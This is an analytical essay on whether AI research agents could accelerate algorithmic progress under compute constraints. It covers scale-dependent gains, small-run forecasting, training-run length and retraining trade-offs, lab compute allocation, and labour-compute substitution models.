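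If agents could predict how the largest models would behave from experiments on the smallest, a company could skip the sizes in between. How many it could skip depends on why results from small models fail to hold in larger ones.

### How small tests mislead

Some gains shrink as models grow. In the benchmarks of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), several new optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at training models with under 1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

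Other results reverse as models grow. A developer who is short of text can train on the same text many times. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 passes through some Wikipedia-based text than with 24, while an 80-million-parameter model did better with 24. A team that chose the number of passes using the smaller model would have made the larger one worse, even though it was little more than twice the size.

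Sometimes an idea is good but has a fault that appears only in larger models. Neural networks have shortcuts that carry information past each layer, and "hyper-connections" add more of them and let the model learn how to mix them. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reported that hyper-connections made training unstable in a 27-billion-parameter model. That model still beat an ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, and a constrained version of hyper-connections, mHC, removed the instability. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) described a harsher test on a 230-billion-parameter model, with weights moving ten times as far as usual at each step. The gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights, spiked to about 1.9 million with mHC but stayed bounded with a simpler design.

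Bad tuning can also make a good idea seem to fail at scale. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Muon and two related optimizers trained models about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly vanished when they used the wrong rules to adjust the training settings to the model's size. They suspect that poor settings explain most of the disagreement among earlier studies, including the gap between Moonshot's 2x speedup for Muon and the 1.1x in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Agents could help a lot with tuning, since it is tedious and every attempt gets a score.

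### Gains that grow with scale

An improvement is *scale-independent* if its compute multiplier stays about the same however much compute a training run uses, and *scale-dependent* if the multiplier changes with compute, usually by growing. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network in a steady range, is the standard scale-independent example, because it sped up the small networks of 2016 and still helps today's models. The Transformer is the standard scale-dependent example, because its advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute.

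A common formula for how training error falls with compute makes the difference precise. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, use this version:

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^(−γ)

Here *C* is training compute, *L* is the model's prediction error (its "loss"), and *L∞* is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers estimate *α* and *γ* from experiments. A change that lowers *α* without changing *γ* has the same multiplier at every scale, while one that raises *γ* becomes more valuable as a company adds compute.

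Suppose two methods tie in a small test, but *γ* is 0.08 for the old one and 0.10 for the new one. With 10,000 times as much compute, the new method does as well as the old one would with 100,000 times as much, so the multiplier is 10x. Nobody could have seen this advantage from the small test alone.

If most valuable insights behave like this, automated researchers need large runs to recognise them. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The essay summarises research by his group at the University of Chicago, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes that research in full.

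The group first estimated multipliers from published results. They credited the Transformer with 20–50x and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, with 7–11x, and classed both as scale-dependent. They estimated about 1.7x each for layer normalisation and rotary embeddings (which mark each token's place in the text) and classed these as scale-independent. Josephson estimated that perhaps 99% of all past gains were scale-dependent.

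The group then trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 at two sizes and measured how many training steps each variant needed to match the error an unmodified model reached after 50,000 steps. They used a different target for variants that never reached that error.

| Change | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
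| Rotary embeddings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run the same calculation) | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| These three together | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at fewer earlier ones) | 0.52x | 0.96x |

As Josephson's argument predicts, the last two changes badly hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one. But neither became a gain at the larger size, and the supposedly scale-independent changes lost about half of their combined value when the model roughly doubled in size. Both attention variants also reached a lower error than the unmodified larger model, which is inconsistent with multipliers below 1 as the paper defines them. The runs covered only 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps of full training, and the group did not test the Transformer against an older design or try mixture-of-experts.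 The strongest evidence for the 99% is therefore the literature review.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did test the Transformer against the LSTM, using models of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They fitted curves to the results and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the scale they took for 2023. (The larger figures that Epoch AI discussed came from an older version of the paper.) The improvements they reviewed add up to a multiplier of about 3,360x between 2012 and 2023:

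- 352x from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers;
- 3.7x from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data;
- 2.6x from the scale-independent changes.

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. They still made up most of the total when the team varied the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's *γ* by 25%. At around 10^15 operations, all the changes the team tested gave a combined gain of only about 7.9x.

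But a gain that grows with scale may still be visible in a small test. The Transformer already had a clear lead over the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that all the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Agents with very little compute could have found that the Transformer was good, but they would have needed larger runs to find out how good.

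The better balance of model size and data was much harder to see. In 2020 a team at OpenAI used fairly small runs to work out a rule that favoured large models trained on relatively little data. DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model replaced that rule. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the two rules give about the same efficiency within the range OpenAI tested and diverge beyond it. Later researchers traced the error to small model sizes and two technical choices in how the OpenAI team trained and counted.

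Epoch AI later called the argument that scale dependence creates a compute bottleneck "suggestive" but the empirical evidence for it "shaky", partly because that evidence rests heavily on a long extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. Capabilities also kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. The essay suggests that automated researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding ideas that scale unusually well or by accumulating many scale-independent gains, though the author thinks both are probably hard, since otherwise people would have found such ideas already. They might also make better data and training tasks, where the bottleneck may be weaker, but the author doesn't know how far that could go.

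### Closing the gaps and running sizes together

Even if a company still has to test ideas at every size, agents could cut much of the waiting. Suppose it starts with 100 ideas and has four sizes to test, each needing ten times the compute of the one before. Of the 100 ideas, 20 pass the first size, 4 pass the second and 1 passes the third. Every run takes a week, because larger runs get more chips, and people need another week between sizes to read the results and set up the next test.

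| Plan | Weeks | Units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| One size at a time, with a week between sizes | 7 | 1,700 |
| One size at a time, with no gaps | 4 | 1,700 |
| The two smallest sizes together, then the others | 3 | 2,500 |
| All four sizes at once | 1 | 111,100 |

Closing the gaps between scale-up experiments saves human time and calendar time but no compute. There is fairly good evidence that agents could handle the individual steps, since OpenAI's staff already rely on them to launch and repair runs. But there seems to be no published test in which agents take ideas through the whole series of experiments.

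Testing an idea at several sizes at once saves calendar time but uses more compute, because the company runs large tests of ideas that would have failed small ones. Overlapping the two smallest sizes saves a week but uses about 50% more compute. Running all four sizes together takes 65 times as much compute, so a company would do it only for a few very promising ideas. Agents can set up the parallel runs, but people could too, so the main obstacle is the supply of chips.

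Testing many changes in one run, as Reflection AI does, saves compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes they tested gave a 7.9x gain together, while multiplying their separate gains predicted 21.7x. A combined run can therefore do well even if some of the changes contribute nothing or do slight harm, and finding those changes takes further runs.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

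The most direct way to skip a large test is to predict its result. Researchers can do several small runs, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the larger scale. To make the runs smaller, they can shrink the model, shorten the training, or do both in proportion. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that doing both is the most common approach for large language models.

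Wang and colleagues built ArchSpace, a public platform for comparing network designs, around this method. A proposed design has to beat the existing one at five training budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The smallest version of the test uses one run per budget and reuses the older design's settings. The most thorough version tries, for example, 16 combinations of settings on each of four to six model sizes at every budget, for a total of 320 to 480 runs.

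That is a lot of runs for people to set up and watch, but together they need only about 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of a 10^26-operation frontier run. Agents could easily make such testing routine. That would save people time, and also compute whenever a good forecast replaced a large test.

The forecasts can be very accurate. Wang and colleagues' curves matched the measured errors of their runs to within about 0.25% on average and predicted longer runs to within about 1%. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a DeepSeek team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used 1,000 times less compute.

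But small inaccuracies in these forecasts matter. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model's error falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in error can equal a 40% difference in compute. By the same arithmetic, a forecast that is off by 1% in error is off by about 20% in compute, as much as the 1.2x gains that companies find most often. Comparing two designs partly solves this if both forecasts are wrong in the same direction. Even so, curves from small runs are probably accurate enough to identify a 2x multiplier but too rough to confirm many of the 1.2x ones.

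Forecasts also go out of date when the training method changes. König and colleagues cite several studies in which a curve held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Agents that improve the data every week would keep invalidating their own forecasts. The agents could refit the curves at small sizes with little compute, but small runs can't show whether the new curves still hold at larger sizes. König and colleagues stress that checking this requires larger runs.

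Theory can also replace some experiments. Qiu and colleagues derived their rules by working out how each optimizer behaves as a network gets wider, which took only a few lines of math per optimizer. With similar rules for older optimizers, researchers can tune a small model and reuse the settings on one orders of magnitude larger. Agents are well suited to deriving such rules, because small experiments can quickly test a rule and each good rule saves compute on many later runs.

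Stress tests, such as the very large steps in the 2026 test of hyper-connections, are another way to find large-scale problems early. If a fault that normally appears in a trillion-parameter model also appears in a smaller one under harsher conditions, agents can find and fix it weeks earlier. But stress tests may also cause faults that would never occur in a normal run, and miss faults that come from size alone.

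### Stopping bad runs and choosing better ideas

An agent that watches every run can save compute and human time by stopping runs as soon as they are clearly broken. If 40% of a company's test runs are faulty and agents stop them a quarter of the way through, the company saves 30% of its test compute. Agents are already good at noticing and repairing broken runs, so this is one of the safer gains to expect.

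Stopping a run because it is *losing* is riskier. Wang and colleagues compare designs only at the end of training, because the ranking can change as the training steps get smaller, which they do over the last fifth of the run in the main experiments. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes the same problem with optimizers, where one method may lead halfway through training and another at the end. Muon's misleading early lead in the 800-million-parameter model could have caused the opposite mistake, which is trusting a method because it starts well. Agents could learn from thousands of past runs which early signs to trust, but the savings would depend on how often the eventual winner starts slowly.

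Barnett expects researchers who are short of compute to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. So people could already save more compute than they do, and some of the savings from agents would come from steps people would take themselves if chips were scarcer.

Choosing better ideas at the start would save human time and compute, though perhaps less compute than one might expect. In the example with 100 ideas, if agents could throw out half of them beforehand without losing the good one, compute would fall only from 1,700 units to 1,350, because the one test at the largest size still takes 1,000. Avoiding one failed test at that size would save 1,000 units, nearly three times as much.

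The most valuable judgement is knowing which ideas will fail at scale after doing well in every smaller test. Good human researchers seem to have some of this skill. Josephson accepts researcher Tom Davidson's point that people can use taste and theory to extrapolate from small experiments, but replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now run on dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which may be enough to reveal many scale-dependent ideas. There is little evidence that agents have this judgement. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents made poor choices about what to investigate, even though the projects didn't involve predicting results at frontier scale.

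### Ideas that small runs can't reveal

Some abilities appear only once a model is large enough, so, as König and colleagues note, nobody can study them in smaller models. Epoch AI gives training on human feedback and training models to reason at length as likely examples. Both would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, but they became very important with models like GPT-4 and GPT-5. Researchers could think of the ideas early, but they had to try them on strong models to find out whether they worked.

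Other ideas take little compute to find. Barnett looked at 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways to do exactly the same calculation. An agent can confirm such an improvement by checking that the answers match and timing the calculation, so it may need hardly any scale-up experiments, though testing some of these improvements takes many chips for a short time.

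Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so they are better evidence of the compute needed to find ideas than to prove them. Finding ideas is also taking more compute. Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5x a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in this group would need about 10^24 operations by 2028, or 1% to 10% of what a frontier training run used in 2025.

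Agents could probably skip many of the medium-sized test runs for code that runs faster, for large gains that show up clearly in small models, and for changes whose effects follow a well-tested curve. They would still need large runs to confirm small gains, to find faults that appear only at scale, and to discover abilities that weak models don't have. If the most important ideas depend on such abilities, agents will still have to wait for large runs however fast they work, and adding more agents will mainly lengthen the queue.

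## Would training runs and compute planning still hold a discovery back?

An idea that has passed every test still has to go into a training run, which takes weeks or months whether people or agents designed it. Tom Davidson estimated that a leading company's run takes about three months in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Newer figures are scarce. Three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026, but their runs may have overlapped, so the finish dates don't show how long each took.

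The length of a run depends on three quantities:

run length = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

A run of 10^26 operations on 34,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, takes about 12 weeks. Agents could raise the useful operations per second by writing faster code and preventing crashes. A 25% increase would shorten the run to under 10 weeks. Agents can't add chips through research alone, but an algorithmic insight reduces the compute needed for training, so it can also shorten the run.

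### Spending a gain on speed

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson ask whether AI that fully automates AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Long training runs are an obvious obstacle, because each generation of AI has to finish training before it can help build the next.

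Eth and Davidson argue that a company doesn't have to use a whole efficiency gain to train a more capable model. Suppose runs take two months and training becomes 30x more efficient. The company could cut the next run to a third of that length and still give the model 10x more effective compute. If it shortened each run this way, training would take less and less time. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, though they treat the question as open.

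A company can make the same trade with a single discovery. Suppose it has planned a 12-week run on a fixed cluster, and its agents prove a 4x multiplier just before the run starts. The last column uses Amodei's hypothetical coding scores, in which a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points.

| Length of the new run | Effective compute, compared with the planned model | Cluster time saved | Gain in coding score |
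|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1x | 9 weeks | none |
| 6 weeks | 2x | 6 weeks | 6 points |
| 12 weeks | 4x | none | 12 points |

With the 3-week run, the company gets its planned model nine weeks early. With the 6-week run, it gets half the improvement of the 12-week run in half the time, and can then start another run with whatever its agents have found since. If discoveries come slowly, the 12-week run is usually better, because there will be little new to add to a second run.

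The table assumes that the cluster can use its chips as efficiently in a short run as in a long one. That is easy if the new method needs fewer training steps. If it makes each step smaller instead, each chip has less work per step and spends more of its time exchanging results. Davidson makes a similar assumption in his note and writes that retraining could slow progress much more if the assumption is wrong. Training by trial and error also has a minimum duration. If a practice task takes an agent ten hours, extra chips allow more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes ten hours.

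### Restarting or waiting

Companies normally save a late idea for the next training run, but a large multiplier can justify restarting the current one. Suppose a company is three weeks into a 12-week run when its AI agents prove a method that multiplies effective compute by four. If it restarts with the new method, it can train for nine weeks and still finish on the planned date. Those nine weeks equal 36 weeks with the old method, so the model gets 3x the planned effective compute.

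In general, if a multiplier *m* arrives in week *t*, restarting gives a better model by week 12 whenever *m* × (12 − *t*) is more than 12. That holds until week 9 for a 4x multiplier, week 6 for a 2x multiplier, and week 2 for a 1.2x multiplier. So companies will usually save the small gains, which they find most often, for the next run, but they could restart for a rare large one. Agents that finish the scale-up experiments a few weeks sooner would make restarting worthwhile more often.

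A company that finds a 2x efficiency gain every month can't restart training each time, or it would never finish a model. It has to freeze its methods at some point and accept that the model will be slightly out of date. On a fixed cluster, a run of length *T* gets compute in proportion to *T*, but its methods are *T* old when it ends. If software efficiency doubles every *D* months, the model's effective compute for a given finish date is therefore proportional to *T* × 2^(−*T*/*D*), which is largest when *T* is about 1.4 × *D*.

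At 4x a year, software doubles every six months, and this rule gives runs of nearly nine months. If it doubled every month, the best run would last about six weeks. The three-month runs of 2025 were already much shorter than the rule's optimum, so companies evidently have other reasons to finish early, such as competition. But faster progress probably does favor shorter runs, and Forethought makes the same point without the formula. Companies choose how long their runs last, and a company whose models go out of date quickly has a strong reason to shorten them.

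### How much retraining slows acceleration

If a company uses part of each software gain to shorten training runs, it has less left for making its AI better at research. In Forethought's note, Davidson's median guess is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the length of the run, which takes one more doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. This estimate applies only if software progress would accelerate without retraining, which depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

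Retraining would slow acceleration most in the scenarios where progress would otherwise be fastest. If software had to double only once before the pace of progress doubled, retraining would raise that to two doublings, so acceleration would take twice as long.

Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models that start when AI has just automated all of AI research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it did in 2025. The models calculate how many months it takes for the equations to reach infinite capability. Real progress would hit some other limit first, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the numbers.

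| Software doublings needed before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first estimate. The first estimate assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so runs are already short when full automation arrives. The spreadsheets assume that runs still take 30 or 100 days at that point. If automation arrives in stages, as it has so far, the 20% estimate is probably more relevant, but only if companies do shorten their runs along the way.

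The spreadsheets may also understate how much retraining slows progress. They split compute equally between research and training, and they assume that all new training builds on the model's earlier training. A company that had to train every model from scratch couldn't progress faster than the spreadsheets predict and might progress considerably slower.

### Improving a model without a new run

A company can also use some discoveries without starting a new model. The closest substitute is to train an existing model further. In the 12-week example, if the 4x method works on the finished model, three more weeks of training add the equivalent of 12 weeks with the old method and bring the model to 2x effective compute. Training a new model to that level would take six weeks.

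Training an existing model further can make use of better data, and sometimes a better optimizer. A new network design usually needs a new run, because the old weights don't fit it. Further training also can't change the model's size, and a model that is small for the amount of training it has had gains less and less from more training.

Fine-tuning, shorter training aimed at particular skills or behaviour, often takes much less compute, as do better tools and instructions around the model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of these kinds often helped as much in a particular domain as using more than five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times. Those gains may not carry over to other domains, but a gain in AI research alone would be enough to speed up the next discovery. Faster code for running a model also takes effect at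 once. If it doubles the model's speed, the same chips can run twice as many agents.

OpenAI's data suggest that a company can make a lot of progress without better pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction error of its models after pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training stages and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI may still have done new pretraining runs in those years, perhaps to make its models cheaper. The company admits that it had little data for the test, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that its way of measuring the error produced part of the pattern.

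Even so, this is good evidence that large gains can reach customers without better pretraining, but weaker evidence that they can do so quickly, because training a model to reason may itself need a large run. Pretraining has also improved again since GPT-5.3, so the most capable models may depend more on long runs in 2026 than in 2024.

### Finding room in the compute plan

Once an idea is ready for a large run, it still needs chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example of how a company might divide its compute. About two-thirds goes to research and training that make its models more capable, and about a fifth goes to serving customers. Another 7% is idle because chips are broken, held as spares, or not yet in use. The rest goes to safeguards and other research. In a company like this, a new method has to take chips from an already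 approved project.

Agents could speed up three parts of this process:

- *Forecasting what the method is worth.* A research lead who has to give up chips will want to know what the company gets in return. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Anthropic has a whole team, called Science of Scaling, that works partly on reducing uncertainty before the company spends the compute. Agents could run the small tests and fit the curves within days. That would often be enough to justify moving chips for a 2x multiplier, though not for many 1.2x ones.
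- *Rescheduling.* Agents can work out which jobs could pause, which could move to older chips, and where a large enough block will become free. They can also put idle chips back to work sooner.
- *Porting code.* Large companies often use several kinds of chip, and a method that runs well on Nvidia's may be slow on Google's or Amazon's until somebody adapts the code. If agents can do that in a day or two, the company can put the run wherever there is room.

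Much of the planning delay comes from waiting for the next planning meeting. If a company divides its chips once a quarter, an idea that is ready at a random time waits 6.5 weeks on average for the next plan. If agents keep the plan up to date and managers approve changes weekly, the average wait is half a week. This cuts the total delay, including a 12-week training run, from 18.5 weeks to 12.5. If doubling effective compute also shortens the run to 6 weeks, the total falls to 6.5 weeks.

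These savings depend on having chips that the company can free at short notice. Agents can't make chips on order arrive sooner by rescheduling work, and a data centre without enough electricity can't run all its chips. Companies can sometimes rent more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company with money could therefore still outbid other users for some time. But the essay suggests that the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as the world makes chips.

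There are already some signs that compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a May 2026 finding that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought that compute prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows. Better algorithms make each chip more valuable, including to competitors who want to rent it.

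Serving customers also limits the chips available for training. A company that diverts chips from customers to a training run loses revenue it needs to buy more chips, and it may break contracts. Agents could reduce this conflict by finding ways to serve customers with fewer chips. They could also run research on customer-serving chips when demand is low, though a frontier training run needs one large block of chips for weeks and doesn't fit well into gaps of a few hours.

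Managers may also choose to keep chips away from research. Larsen and Dean want companies to limit the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they aren't very confident in the details of the proposal. Such a cap would hold discoveries back even if agents could test them quickly.

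### How Anthropic divides its research compute

Real figures on how labs divide their compute are hard to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists the division of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety work. For research that AI carried out, about 12% of the compute went to safety work.

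The 12% is the share of agent-led research compute that went to safety projects, not the agents' share of all research compute, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic regards both figures as conservative, because it classified compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Anthropic also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips, Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

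The two figures give a rough upper limit on how much research compute went to agent-led research. If agent-led research had used more than half of the total, the 12% of its compute spent on safety would have exceeded 6% of the total, even if nobody else at Anthropic had spent any compute on safety. So agent-led research probably used no more than about half of the research compute that week, allowing for rounding and assuming that Anthropic measured both figures in the same way. The true share could be far lower.

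Anthropic's figures don't show how compute was divided among frontier runs, experiments and running the agents, the split that would matter most here. Shortening frontier runs would free a lot of chips for experiments if those runs took most of the compute, but would barely help if they took only a tenth. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland suggests separating AI research, safety research and service to customers, which would still leave training and experiments in one category.

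### Agents need chips too

Unlike human researchers, research agents run on chips, which may be the same ones used for the experiments they launch. Automation therefore adds a new demand to the compute plan. Larsen and Dean define internal inference as running models for the company's own purposes, including coding agents, evaluations and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. All three are likely to grow as agents do more research.

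In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, but it hasn't published how many chips they needed. OpenAI's median researcher was spending $600 a day on agents. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, which is a guess, that would pay for about eight chips around the clock, or about 8,000 chips for 1,000 such researchers. OpenAI's figure includes the profit margin in its customer prices, and the heaviest users spend far more than the median. Still, this suggests that agents were a noticeable expense in mid-2026 but did not yet use most of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of chips.

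Agents might also have to produce more of their own training data. Today's models learned about the Transformer from many human-written explanations and programs. If agents invent a better design, no such material will exist for it, and the next models may be worse at working with it than with the Transformer. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought argues that AI could write the missing material and construct better examples than people can, but that this would take time and scarce compute. Forethought treats this as a one-off slowdown and doesn't expect it to stop progress from accelerating.

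Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research, apart from its frontier runs, and keeps doubling the number it gives to agents.

| Chips running agents | Chips running experiments | Loss of experiment compute at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90,000 | |
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 11% |
| 40,000 | 60,000 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 67% |

The first doubling of the number of agents takes few chips, and it may save as much compute as it uses if the extra agents prevent enough failed runs. The last doubling takes a very large number of chips. Faster code for running models would help with every doubling, because the company could double its agents without giving them more chips. But the agents would still launch more experiments, which also need chips.

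The best split of chips between agents and experiments depends on how well extra research labour can replace experiments. If agents can learn as much from one careful test as people learn from five careless ones, the company might reasonably give the agents 40,000 chips. If most agents are already waiting for results at that point, giving them 80,000 would double the number who want to run experiments and cut the chips left for experiments by two-thirds.

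## Would experiment compute remain the binding limit?

A company with a fixed stock of chips could speed up its research enormously if agents can reason their way to answers that people now get by running experiments. Otherwise, extra agents will add little. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another.

### The argument for a limit

The case that compute will hold automated research back has four premises:

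1. Software progress needs experiments, because researchers can't reliably tell from theory which ideas will work.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. More or better researchers can get more out of each unit of compute, but only up to some point.
4. A company can multiply its research labour much faster than its chips, since better software lets the same chips run more and better agents.

If all four are true, even unlimited agents would give only a limited speed-up. Most of the disagreement is about where the point in the third premise lies. Automation would hardly matter if it is at 1.5 times today's pace, but if it is at 100 times, the limit would matter only after AI had already changed radically.

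Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note by Tom Davidson, describes why sceptics expect that a company with a fixed number of chips could not keep improving its software at top speed. In their view, ideas get harder to find, so each new gain takes more experiments than the last. Once agents get as much as possible from every experiment, progress slows again.

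Experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The estimate counts any training that didn't directly shape a released model as an experiment. A shortage would therefore affect most of the company's use of research compute. Experiments on that scale may also waste a lot of compute that agents could save.

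### A formula for the ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [a × L^r + (1 − a) × K^r]^(1/r)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is experiment compute, each set to 1 at today's level. The formula raises each input to the power *r*, takes a weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/*r*. Labour has weight *a*, so 1% more labour than today raises the pace by *a*%. The power *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*).

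If *r* is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. As *L* grows, *L^r* shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/*r*). With equal weights and *r* = −0.2, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. At *r* = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, *L^a* × *K*^(1−*a*), which has no ceiling. The next table keeps compute fixed and the weights equal.

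| r | Elasticity | Pace with 10x labour | Pace with 100x labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.3x | 4x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

The last row is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work speeding up. At *r* = −1, research is a fixed sequence of thinking and machine time. At higher values of *r*, careful thought can replace some of the experiment runs.

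The first tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in every row, so a company whose agents had made it 2.5 times as fast would have little idea whether its ceiling was 4x or 32x.

Even a low ceiling on the speedup would allow very fast progress for a while. If software now improves 4x a year, a company working at four times the current pace would improve it 4^4, or 256x, in a year. Progress could therefore be fast enough to alarm most people even if compute is a bottleneck.

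Sceptics have usually taken their values of *r* from other industries. Davidson quotes an Epoch AI post that uses an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than 6x. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of *r* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of roughly 2x to 100x.

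### The same data, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies' response shows how well compute can replace researchers. If the two are good substitutes, a company buys so much more compute when its price falls that compute takes a growing share of its spending. If they are complements, compute's share shrinks.

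Regressing log compute per employee on the log ratio of wages to compute prices gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes and rule out a ceiling on research progress from limited compute.

A second version of the analysis counts the experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models instead of its total research compute. With this change, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra labour can't replace experiments at all.

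The same purchases can imply very different elasticities of substitution between compute and labor, depending on whether we count total compute or full-size experiments. Suppose a company's wages and headcount stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the company buys 100 times as much. Counting total compute, the elasticity is 2. But if its frontier runs also grew 100-fold, each full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company runs the same number as before. Because the number of experiments didn't fall when their price rose, the elasticity is 0 by this measure.

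The estimate depends on whether researchers learn from the total amount of compute or from tests near frontier scale. The second version still allows smaller tests. Researchers who can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run get a thousand times as many experiments. But this doesn't change the estimated elasticity as long as their skill at extrapolating stays the same. Agents would loosen the limit only if they kept getting better at extrapolating.

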